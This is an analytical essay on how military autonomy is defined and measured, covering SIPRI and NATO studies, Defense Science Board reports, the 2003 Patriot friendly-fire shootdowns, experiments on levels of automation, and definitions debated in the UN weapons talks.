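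Scharre called the dimensions independent, meaning that a machine's position on one does not determine its position on the others. For example, some weapons can fire without anyone approving the target, even though their target-recognition software is technically closer to basic automation than to autonomy. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, such software has worked on the same principle since the 1970s, by comparing what the sensors detect with a stored library of signatures. It often recognises tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed and submarines by sound. The dimensions may still be linked in practice, because a commander who trusts a sophisticated classifier is more likely to let it act alone.

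Scharre wrote that autonomy exists on "three spectrums simultaneously", but only complexity clearly varies by degree, and he found no clear boundaries within it. The type of decision is a list, because navigating, classifying and firing have no natural order. Ranking them by risk would require a further judgement, and the ranking would change with the place and the mission. The command relationship, as Scharre described it, has three named positions.

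### SIPRI's count of functions

Scharre presented the three dimensions side by side, while Boulanin and Verbruggen put the type of decision first. They divided military systems into functions, then examined what the machine could do and what role a person had in each function. They also allowed for change over time, including "sliding autonomy", in which a system moves between partial and full autonomy as its mission, surroundings or legal limits change.

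They applied the method to 381 military systems from twelve countries, using public sources up to April 2017. They looked for autonomous functions in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and monitoring the machine's own condition. The totals varied greatly by function.

| Function | Number of systems |
| --- | --- |
| Directing some of their own movement | 277 of the 336 that can move |
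| Carrying out some part of targeting | 154 of 381 |
| Recognising targets but leaving the decision to attack to an operator | 50 of the 154 |
| Attacking targets without an operator's direct involvement | 49 of the 154 |
| Recognising targets, with no clear public evidence on whether they can attack alone | 31 of the 154 |

Most of the 49 systems that could attack without an operator's direct involvement protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, usually under human supervision. If "autonomous system" meant any machine with an autonomous function, the term would cover both a drone that lands by itself and a gun that fires by itself.

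These figures do not show what share of the world's weapons can attack on their own, because Boulanin and Verbruggen included only systems with at least one autonomous function, left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, and described their list as incomplete.

Even a count by function can exaggerate what a machine does. Most of the systems said to navigate autonomously only follow coordinates that a person has entered. The MQ-4C Triton, a long-range surveillance aircraft, can plan its own route, but people still set its speed, altitude and objective. "Navigation" is therefore still too broad for an engineer, who would have to divide it into choosing a destination, planning a route and following one.

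SIPRI's account also wrongly attributes to Williams the British definition of an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent. Williams was quoting the Ministry of Defence, and went on to advise against defining "autonomous system" at all.

### A multinational study without a consensus

Williams reached that position through a study in 2013 and 2014, part of a programme in which 19 countries, NATO and the European Union worked together on military capabilities. NATO's transformation command led the project on autonomy. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, Britain and the United States contributed, and the Netherlands did substantial work though formally an observer. Separate teams studied definitions, law, human factors and ethics, military operations, and technology.

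For the study of definitions, Williams looked for common themes in mostly public documents, built a list of the basic components of autonomy, and presented it to experts at several workshops. In this list, an autonomous agent has goals, senses itself and its surroundings, interprets what it senses, generates possible courses of action, chooses among them, evaluates the results and adapts. The experts discussed the list at length but did not agree on how best to describe an autonomous system.

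The list describes dogs, and perhaps ants, at least as well as it describes drones, so computer scientists at the workshops suggested adding computer programming to the definition to exclude animals. The participants also had to decide how many of the components a machine needs to meet the definition. Earlier drafts had required all the characteristics on a list, but the participants preferred to require only one.

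The workshops collected expert opinion but did not test whether engineers or officers could apply a definition consistently. The experts' failure to agree does not show that nobody could write a workable definition.

Williams proposed defining "autonomous functioning" instead, as the ability of a system, platform or piece of software "to complete a task without human intervention", through behaviour that arises when a computer program interacts with its surroundings. The design, the mission, the surroundings, and law or policy determine which functions are autonomous and how far people can direct or cancel them.

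The definition's reference to computer programming excludes animals, but it also excludes old contact mines, which have no program and still sink ships without human approval. Williams added an optional sentence that contrasts autonomous functions with automated ones, whose inputs and rules are fixed. He thought that most of the defence systems people called autonomous were automatic by this standard. The contrast brings complexity back into a definition that was supposed to direct attention to human control.

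Kuptel and Williams (2014) set out the project's advice to governments in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, published that October. They wrote that ideally nobody would use the term "autonomous system", but accepted that it was too common to abolish. They compared it to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled", which might have made sense when radios were new but is uninformative now that almost every military vehicle has one. They wanted officials to talk about the type of decision, the degree of human control and who is accountable. But they kept using "autonomous systems" in their own headings, and NATO published Williams's chapter in a book called *Autonomous Systems*.

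### Why autonomy is unlike mass

Williams gave a deeper reason for the disagreement. He argued that autonomy is relational, unlike a machine's mass or temperature, so a statement about autonomy is incomplete until the speaker specifies the task, the people who might otherwise perform it, and the conditions.

The patrol aircraft illustrates his point. Suppose its software classifies boats and refers uncertain cases to the operator. It refers about 1 boat in 100 on a clear day and about 1 in 5 in heavy rain. With 200 boats in the strait, the operator receives about 2 requests on the clear day and 40 in the rain. The software and the commander's orders are the same on both days, but the aircraft depends on its operator twenty times as often in the rain.

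The word "system" adds to the problem because it can cover more or less. A Predator flies with nobody aboard, but its pilot and ground crew are part of the system that makes it useful. Williams listed systems nested inside one another, from a microchip, through an aircraft and its control station, to a whole national defence. A machine may be independent at one scale and a small part of a human organisation at the next. He therefore thought a completely autonomous defence system was impossible, as it always includes people somewhere.

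Williams was right that a label for a machine's autonomy is incomplete without the machine's context, but a quantity that depends on context can still have a numerical value. An aircraft, for example, would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, and engineers can measure its weight once they know where it is. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, who defined autonomy as a robot's ability to cope with variation in its surroundings. He wrote that researchers often measure it by relating the amount of variation to the average time between failures. Such a measure may be continuous, or an engineer may divide it into levels, so Williams's argument leaves open whether autonomy comes in degrees or steps.

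### Delegation within boundaries

In November 2014, the month after the multinational project published its advice, the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board for a new study of autonomy. The board's 2016 report revised its 2012 definition of autonomy, replacing "programmed boundaries" with the boundaries of a delegated decision.

The new wording adds the person who grants the authority. A programmed boundary stays in place until somebody rewrites the software, but a commander sets the boundary of a delegated decision and can change it from one patrol to the next. Judged by delegation, the patrol aircraft's weapon release has no autonomy while its missiles are locked.

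The Board also addressed command, which it said the 2012 study had recognised as an unsolved problem but had not addressed. People would define the limits of a machine's behaviour when they designed it and set the parameters of each mission. Machines might learn and adapt within those limits, but only people could change the mission parameters or the rules of engagement. The Board also widened the subject by distinguishing autonomy "in motion", in robots and vehicles, from autonomy "at rest", in software that plans or advises.

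The Defense Science Board called a machine autonomous only if it had been delegated authority and could also choose among courses of action. A gun that follows fixed rules could therefore be given authority to fire and still be only automated.

The Board's list of what people need from a machine that works with them is more useful to engineers. They must be able to see the machine's current state (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability), intervene in time to correct or stop it (directability), and examine a record of its reasoning afterwards (auditability). A tester can check each of these more easily than "autonomy".

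### Testing the phrase "human-supervised"

Williams found simple levels helpful to policymakers but too ambiguous for engineers. The opposite view is that doctrine needs a broad spectrum because it must cover every kind of machine, and engineers need fixed levels because they have to build something definite. One way to test both views is to try writing a contract for the patrol aircraft using a named level, "human-supervised".

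"On the loop" has at least three meanings. For Scharre, the supervisor monitors the machine and can intervene if it fails. In the US Navy's six-level scale, which Williams reproduces, the supervisor must also be able to understand and redirect the system, and the system cannot start anything outside its current tasks. In a Defense Science Board diagram, a person on the loop can permit actions beyond the machine's designed constraints to exploit an opportunity. A supplier reading the contract would not know whether the supervisor may only restrict the aircraft's actions or may also permit additional ones.

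The supplier also would not know which function the phrase applied to. Of the aircraft's four functions, only sensor control has a person on the loop. The table uses invented figures to show "human-supervised" rewritten as a requirement for the camera.

| Element | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Function | Pointing the camera |
| Permitted decision | Choose which boat to look at next, and for how long, up to 90 seconds |
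| Conditions | Inside the patrol area, in daylight, with visibility above 5 kilometres and no more than 200 boats on radar |
| Time limit | Show the next choice 5 seconds before moving; obey an override within 2 seconds in at least 99 per cent of attempts |
| Human action | One operator, with no other aircraft to watch, can pick a boat, hold the camera still or hand control back, but cannot extend the search beyond the patrol area |
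| Fallback | After 10 seconds without a radio link, return to a fixed sweep and propose no targets until the operator reconnects |

A tester can now fail the aircraft if its camera takes three seconds to respond in more than 1 attempt in 100, even though the camera is still "human-supervised" in Scharre's sense. Comparing the table with the Board's list also reveals a gap. Showing the next choice makes the camera predictable and the override makes it directable, but nothing in the table requires a record. The contract needs a seventh element, perhaps a tamper-proof log of every choice and override.

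The table omits complexity, which matters when a system can learn. The navy could accept fixed rules or a neural network if the camera responded to commands in time, but the Defense Science Board warned that initial tests of machines that learn will become outdated. Boulanin and Verbruggen noted that a system may learn something unintended after deployment unless its developers freeze the learning algorithm at the end of training. The contract should therefore either forbid learning in service or specify when the navy must repeat the trials.

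Those trials are expensive. *Illustration: how many overrides to test.* Suppose the camera's true success rate is exactly 99 per cent and each attempt is independent. The chance that it obeys *n* times in a row is

P = 0.99ⁿ.

If overrides succeed 99 per cent of the time, the chance of 299 successes in a row is just under 5 per cent. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at least 99 per cent therefore needs 299 overrides without a failure. If the navy wants the same assurance for every combination of three ranges of visibility, three densities of traffic and three sea states, it needs 27 × 299 = 8,073 overrides. At two minutes each, testing one time limit on one function would take about 269 hours.

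The exercise supports Williams on engineering, because no row of the table could be filled in from the label. It also supports his view of what policymakers gain. A minister who reads "human-supervised" learns that somebody is watching the camera and can take over, which "somewhere on a spectrum" does not convey. The label can also mislead the minister, since it would be equally true of a camera that took thirty seconds to respond to commands.

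Most of the table consists of seconds, kilometres and percentages, which vary continuously, and rounding them to a level would discard information the tester needs. Engineers still need some fixed steps, as the opposite view holds, such as whether the camera waits for approval or moves until someone overrides it. Doctrine can be broad without a spectrum, because the phrase "autonomous functions" covers a submarine, a planning program and a machine that nobody has invented yet without suggesting that all three belong on one scale.

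### The price of precision

With seven elements for each of four functions, describing the patrol aircraft takes 4 × 7 = 28 entries, or 84 if the commander's limits differ between take-off, search and return. A procurement official may have to read them all, but a commander planning tomorrow's patrol probably will not.

Long specifications, like autonomy profiles, are also hard to rank. Suppose a rival aircraft takes 4 seconds to obey an override but works in visibility down to 2 kilometres. Neither aircraft is better overall until someone decides whether a quick override or use in poor visibility matters more.

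Separating the functions creates another weakness. Williams noted that on scales with several dimensions, the way analysts divide and describe the functions can change the result. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested that some functions, such as navigation, may raise few serious legal or ethical concerns, while targeting raises more. The software that points a camera can help decide who might become a target, even though pointing a camera looks like one of the safer functions. If the aircraft needs a camera image to classify a boat, it cannot propose a boat that the camera has never examined. Twenty-eight separate entries could all be correct without showing that connection, so testers would also need to run the functions together.

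Commanders can avoid part of the problem by judging aircraft for a particular job instead of ranking them in general. Scharre suggested replacing "full autonomy" with "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough autonomy for the job. In 2015 he judged that the Global Hawk and Gray Eagle drones already had enough to take off, land and fly between points while a person made the mission decisions. An aircraft without communications could strike fixed targets programmed in advance, but it would need a person to approve a target that turned up unexpectedly. For the patrol aircraft, the commander needs to check only the entries that bear on that patrol. A forecast of 3 kilometres' visibility meets the rival's conditions but not the first aircraft's.

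This is harder in a coalition, where the commander may not have written the specification. Kuptel and Williams pointed out that countries have different rules on what a machine may do within their borders, so allies need to know which functions are autonomous and which decisions each machine may make. They recommended agreeing on a standard way to express the level of human control, but did not propose one. Until allies have such a standard, an officer who borrows another navy's patrol aircraft must either read all 28 entries or rely on a label that the two navies may define differently.

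## What experiments and accidents show about levels, 2003 to the present

An officer who borrows a patrol aircraft labelled "human-supervised" will probably assume that its operator can catch its mistakes. A similar assumption proved wrong in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries with trained crews at their consoles shot down two allied aircraft within a fortnight, killing three aircrew. Psychologists have also tested in experiments whether people perform better or worse as a machine takes over more of their task.

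### How Patriot batteries came to fire on allied aircraft

The US Army uses the Patriot air-defence system against ballistic missiles and aircraft. Hawley, who had worked on Army air defence as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, described the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, as at level 5 on Sheridan's scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as at level 6.

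Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, described the system as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". A person who can only override a system is usually said to be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should have answered, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide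 whether to engage.

The Patriot crew had little information beyond the computer's classification. Its criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was faulty. The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

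The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but used the word to mean that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters. The inquiry's summary does not give the engagement mode. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

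After this accident, commanders apparently wanted another check before each shot. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

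In principle, the standby arrangement gave people more control than ordinary automatic mode. No missile could launch until somebody acted, so the battery was in effect at level 5, with the order to make ready serving as approval. The director either did not know that the order amounted to approval or forgot it under pressure. A level that requires a person to act first does not ensure that the person understands what the action will do.

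### Why supervision failed

Investigators and Hawley disagreed about the second crew's conduct. The official investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the summary took more than 20 months to appear. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight and maintained that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

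Hawley traced the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. Its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using that mode. Confidence grew after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

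The training that remained relied on rote drills and taught crews to trust the system. Crews also had to stay alert in a job that an Army general summed up as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They had some reason to doubt the system, because a reporter who accompanied one battery, quoted in the AI Incident Database, described operators seeing false missile tracks and wondering whether they were real. Hawley concluded that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system".

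Hawley is not a neutral judge, because he had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, which became Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*. But the Defense Science Board (2005) reached a similar view in its own study of Patriot, which described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and advised giving operators more oversight and control. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, when armed forces buy and develop software. It compares the Patriot shootings with the USS John McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software.

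The conditions in Iraq mattered as much as the mode. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during about 41,000 coalition sorties. Adding the two engagements of allied aircraft makes 11, of which 18 per cent were mistakes. Yet there was only one mistake per 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 9,000 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, two of 9,002 engagements, or about 0.02 per cent, would have been mistakes. The comparison is rough, since many radars could see the same aircraft and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track. The automatic mode would be at level 6 in both wars, but it would be far more acceptable in the hypothetical one.

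### Eighteen experiments and one boundary

The Patriot inquiries cannot show how the same crews would have done with more or less automation. Experimenters can test this by varying the automation while people do the same task. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the best-known attempt to combine such experiments, a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and Huiyang Li.

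The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It used the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, and ranked systems higher if they did more within a stage or took over a later stage. None of the experiments compared a machine that did a lot at an early stage with one that did a little at a later stage. Nobody could have ranked those two machines, for the same reason that some autonomy profiles can't be ranked.

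Because the degrees had an order but no distances, the researchers used Kendall's tau, a measure of whether two rankings agree. To calculate it, an analyst takes every pair of conditions and counts the pairs in which more automation went with a higher score (*C*) and those in which it went with a lower one (*D*). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A tau of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means that every increase went with a lower one. Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If performance falls with more automation in two pairs and rises in one, tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

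| What experimenters measured | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

People generally did better with more automation until it failed, and then did worse. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Both performance results are statistically significant, but the result for awareness is borderline and the result for workload could be due to chance.

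The researchers then looked separately at six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In that group, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better and so are better prepared to take over.

On the patrol aircraft, the boundary would lie between software that reports "this boat's track resembles a minelayer's" and software that recommends nominating the boat as a target. The 1978 scale does not treat that change as special. The computer already offers possible actions at the second of its ten levels, so most of the levels are past the boundary. The American directive also draws its line elsewhere.

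An older experiment suggests that performance may also change at a later point, when the computer takes over weapon release. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew with no automation, with a computer that located and identified the target but left weapon release to them, or with full automation. Their tracking errors were highest without automation. They responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the experimenters recommended that pilots keep the final decision to release. The computer identified the target in both automated designs, so the faster responses came from leaving weapon release to the pilots.

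The 2014 analysis is good evidence against treating levels as equal steps, because most of the harm after a failure seems to come with one change. It is weaker evidence for where that change lies. The researchers looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, and a tau of −0.90 shows how consistently performance fell, not how far. The figure also comes from at most four experiments, since at least two of the six have no result for performance after a breakdown, according to a table compiled by Jamieson and Skraaning. Each increase in automation seemed to carry some added risk, so the analysis did not find a safe region below the boundary.

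### Trained crews in nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed out that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students. A student with a few hours' practice may lose track of an automated task that a professional would follow easily. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) re-examined four older studies in nuclear control-room simulators to see whether levels predicted anything for people doing realistic work.

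In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases but concluded, after experts had examined these, that performance had not declined as expected.

In a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce their classification from records of the plant's automatic devices. One index subtracted the number of jobs operators did by hand from the number of automatic actions, and another compared how long each kind of work lasted. The indexes did not match the experts' judgement, and their results varied so much that almost any classification was possible.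 This is a more serious problem for levels than a failed prediction, because a level that observers can't assign consistently has no fixed meaning to test.

The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, people worked more efficiently with more automation when nothing failed (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), but automation had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or how they handled failures. The experiment was small, and most participants were engineers working alone, although the summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

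The second used licensed crews and four degrees of automation, and it became the basis of *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Awareness of the situation *rose* with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The overall result was borderline (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05). The slides give its effect size as 0.30, which seems to come from a separate test for a steady upward trend. The overall figure follows from the F value:

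partial η² = 3F / (3F + 63) = 8.04 / 71.04 = 0.11.

Crews also rated how difficult it was to stay in the loop, and they reported more difficulty with more automation (F(3,63) = 5.12, partial η² = 0.20). Partial η² is the share of the remaining variation that automation accounts for once other factors are set aside. The clearer of the two effects therefore supported the theory that Jamieson and Skraaning were disputing.

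Wickens and colleagues made that point in their reply and raised a more serious objection. The failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, while the computer that guided crews through the procedure kept working, so it is not surprising that crews with more of its help coped at least as well. They added that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The experiment also lacked a measure of routine performance, as the 2019 article acknowledged, although Jamieson and Skraaning had entered a zero for it in their 2018 tables.

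They also doubted that eight crews per condition were enough to show that automation had no effect. *Illustration: eight crews and one failure.* Suppose each crew faces a single failure and has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that all eight crews catch it is

0.8⁸ = 0.17.

About one such experiment in six would therefore record no misses at all, although one crew in five would miss the failure in service.

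These objections do not establish the lumberjack effect for expert crews. The first 2002 experiment did measure both routine work and failures, and it found only the benefit. The Tornado case is closer than the stuck valve to the kind of failure Wickens and colleagues mean, because Patriot itself misclassified the aircraft. But Patriot crews had been taught to trust the system, so we cannot separate the effect of the mode from that of the training.

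### The 2018 exchange over levels

The argument about control rooms was part of a wider exchange in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber opened the exchange by criticising the existing levels because experiments often failed to confirm predictions based on them. Kaber wanted finer levels supported by better data, but defended keeping the concept of levels in the meantime because it was convenient and researchers had nothing better to offer designers.

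Jamieson and Skraaning thought that finer levels would fail as well, because predicting how people perform at each level would take huge amounts of data on particular tasks. Researchers had been asking for such data since the 1950s and still did not have it. They also reported that several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, then dropped those policies because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

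These cases show that a single scale of autonomy levels suits some complex machinery badly, much as the Pentagon's advisers argued in 2012. But they are only anecdotes about how useful levels are, and one show of hands among drilling engineers is weak evidence.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. A presentation hosted by NASA shows one simplification, which reduces the four stages to two, one for assessing the situation and one for deciding and acting. The only remaining boundary between stages is the one that the 2014 analysis found to matter.

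Mica Endsley defended levels on the grounds, as the National Academies later summarised them, that they describe choices every designer has to make. That would be true even if levels could not be used to predict anything about operators. Endsley also predicts an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they must. *From Here to Autonomy* builds a model of human oversight around this problem. Sheridan's scale does not include reliability, so if Endsley is right, the operators of two patrol aircraft at the same level could differ greatly in their readiness to take over, and the operator of the more reliable aircraft might be the less ready.

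The two sides were therefore partly defending different claims. A level can be useful in a specification even though nobody has shown that a commander can use it to predict how often the operator will approve a mistake.

### Newer experiments, and how to test a patrol aircraft

Experiments published in 2025 continued to compare degrees of automation in civilian work that resembles military supervision. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* varied how much of an emergency procedure the computer handled and examined how this affected workload and trust. Both matter to a navy, but a relaxed operator who trusts the software may still miss its errors, as the Patriot crews did.

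In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled studies of partly automated cars because earlier findings on drivers' mental workload conflicted. Some experimenters had found a harmful change, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. All of these drivers were using partial automation, so a scale that puts them at one level cannot account for the differences.

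Suppose a navy wants to know whether its patrol aircraft should recommend boats for nomination or only highlight suspicious tracks. In a laboratory, it could give 200 volunteers the same simplified picture of the strait, randomly assign them to one design or the other, and make the software fail at a chosen moment. Any large difference between the two groups would then be due to the design. But the volunteers would lack an operator's training and would know that no real boat could sink.

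A full simulator with trained operators comes closer to the job, but such crews are scarce and expensive, and realistic scenarios differ in so many ways that the effect of the automation can be hard to separate from the effect of the task. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has combined the two approaches by running three large experiments with novices, then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The navy could do the same, as long as it made the recommendation software itself fail in both settings, not just a radar or a radio.

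Accident inquiries can uncover causes that no experimenter would have thought to include, such as missing codes or an order that meant more than its speaker intended. They are poor at measuring how common a problem is because they start from cases that ended badly. They can also be slow. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aircrew ejected safely. Investigators were still at work when Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* was published, and no one could tell from the shooting alone what the ship's software had done or what its crew had decided.

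The patrol aircraft's log of every proposal and answer would fill part of that gap. The navy could use it to count how often operators accepted a trawler as a minelayer but caught the error before anyone fired, and to check whether they caught such errors less often at the end of a long watch.

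## Where the UN talks would draw a legal line, 2014 to 2026

A log of operators' mistakes can help a navy decide how much to delegate to its patrol aircraft, but it can't settle whether international law should let any navy delegate the decision to fire. Governments have discussed that question in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states decided in 2016, after three informal meetings of experts, to set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a text.

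A treaty on autonomous weapons has to separate weapons that nobody may use, weapons that forces may use under special conditions, and weapons that need no new rules. That takes two lines, one around everything the treaty covers and another inside it around what the treaty bans. The Pentagon's directive mostly needs only one, because it just determines who must approve a weapon. Navies that depend on ship-defence guns such as Phalanx won't join a treaty that bans them. But if the treaty doesn't cover Harpy and similar weapons, governments can sign without changing anything they own.

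In 2018, the group recorded that autonomy is a spectrum and that the functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*). A general threshold based on technical criteria alone could therefore be difficult to define. The group concluded that it had to consider the human role in the use of force.

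### Four definitions and three weapons

Taddeo and Blanchard collected 12 official definitions from states and international organisations. The table compares four of them, including one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. The last three columns apply each definition to an existing weapon.

| Definition | Independence required | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Armed contact mine at sea |
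| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC, 2016 | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Netherlands, 2017 | The same, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | No | Yes, if its crew cannot recall it | Arguably |
| China, 2018 | No human control during the whole task, no way to stop it, and learning that exceeds human expectations | No | No | No |
| France, 2016 | No supervision and no link to the chain of command, probably with self-learning | No | No | No |

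The Dutch definition differs from the ICRC's only in also requiring that people be unable to stop an attack once it is launched. This excludes Phalanx, because sailors can switch the gun off. A supplier could get Harpy excluded too by adding an abort command, even if the crew had no picture of the target and so no reason to use the command.

China defined an autonomous weapon by five characteristics: it is lethal, works without human control, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Among existing weapons, an old contact mine comes closest, since it arguably meets every condition except learning. The fourth condition makes the definition almost useless as the basis for a ban, because the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard note that China's armed forces used a much wider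 definition in 2011, covering weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. China could therefore support a ban in Geneva that did not restrict its own programmes.

France stated that the weapons it was defining did not exist. It expected them to choose targets independently of the criteria programmers had set, and concluded that they would be unpredictable. Taddeo and Blanchard object that such definitions, including Britain's, draw attention away from weapons that armed forces already have.

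Other states drew the line in different places. In 2017, Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time, so its definition depends on quantities that vary continuously. Switzerland included weapons that even partly replace a person in tasks governed by the law of armed conflict. The Swiss definition might cover the patrol aircraft as the navy uses it now, with software proposing targets and an operator approving them.

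The ICRC has since proposed where to put the inner line. In a working paper of August 2026, ICRC (2026) called for banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Tanks and air-defence radars qualify, but a fishing boat laying mines does not, because only its use makes it a military objective. Phalanx and Harpy could stay in service under restrictions, but a sentry gun that fired on intruders by itself could not. The patrol aircraft might be allowed to attack a naval minelayer by itself, but would need a person's decision to attack a fishing boat with mines aboard. Because the ban depends on the target, applying it does not require measuring how autonomous a weapon is.

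China and France have also shifted their positions, at least in practice. Neither blocked the description that the expert group adopted in September 2026. That description is much closer to the ICRC's than to the ones they had offered, but accepting it does not commit either government to banning what it covers.

### Control in place of a definition

Some writers would specify what people must do instead of trying to define autonomy. Richard Moyes of Article 36, the British campaign group that criticised the Ministry of Defence's definition, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and called for it over each individual attack.

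Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, worked out one version in detail. They found the British definition too narrow and the American one too broad. The American test covers Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours while civilians enter and leave the area below. It also covers Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming projectiles and have gone unchallenged in international talks. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had proposed a middle course, counting only weapons complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what they will attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini replied that this would require specifying which kind of complexity matters and how to measure it.

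They argued that people must keep three roles. As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a weapon's error from becoming an unlawful attack. As an *accountability attractor*, a person can answer for what the weapon did. As a *moral agency enactor*, a person makes the decision to use force against human beings, because leaving it to a machine would violate the victims' dignity. The first role comes from the rules that protect civilians and would matter even to someone who gave the dignity argument no weight.

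No single level of human control suits every weapon, so Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed a strict default with exceptions. People would exercise a high level of control over selecting and engaging targets unless states agreed by consensus that less was enough for a specified weapon and use. Missile defence would be an obvious candidate for an exception. The patrol aircraft would still need its operator's approval until states agreed otherwise.

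Under a strict default, any one government could use the treaty's consensus rule to block a relaxation, just as it can now block a new restriction. But states would first have to adopt the default under the same rule, so any of them could block it.

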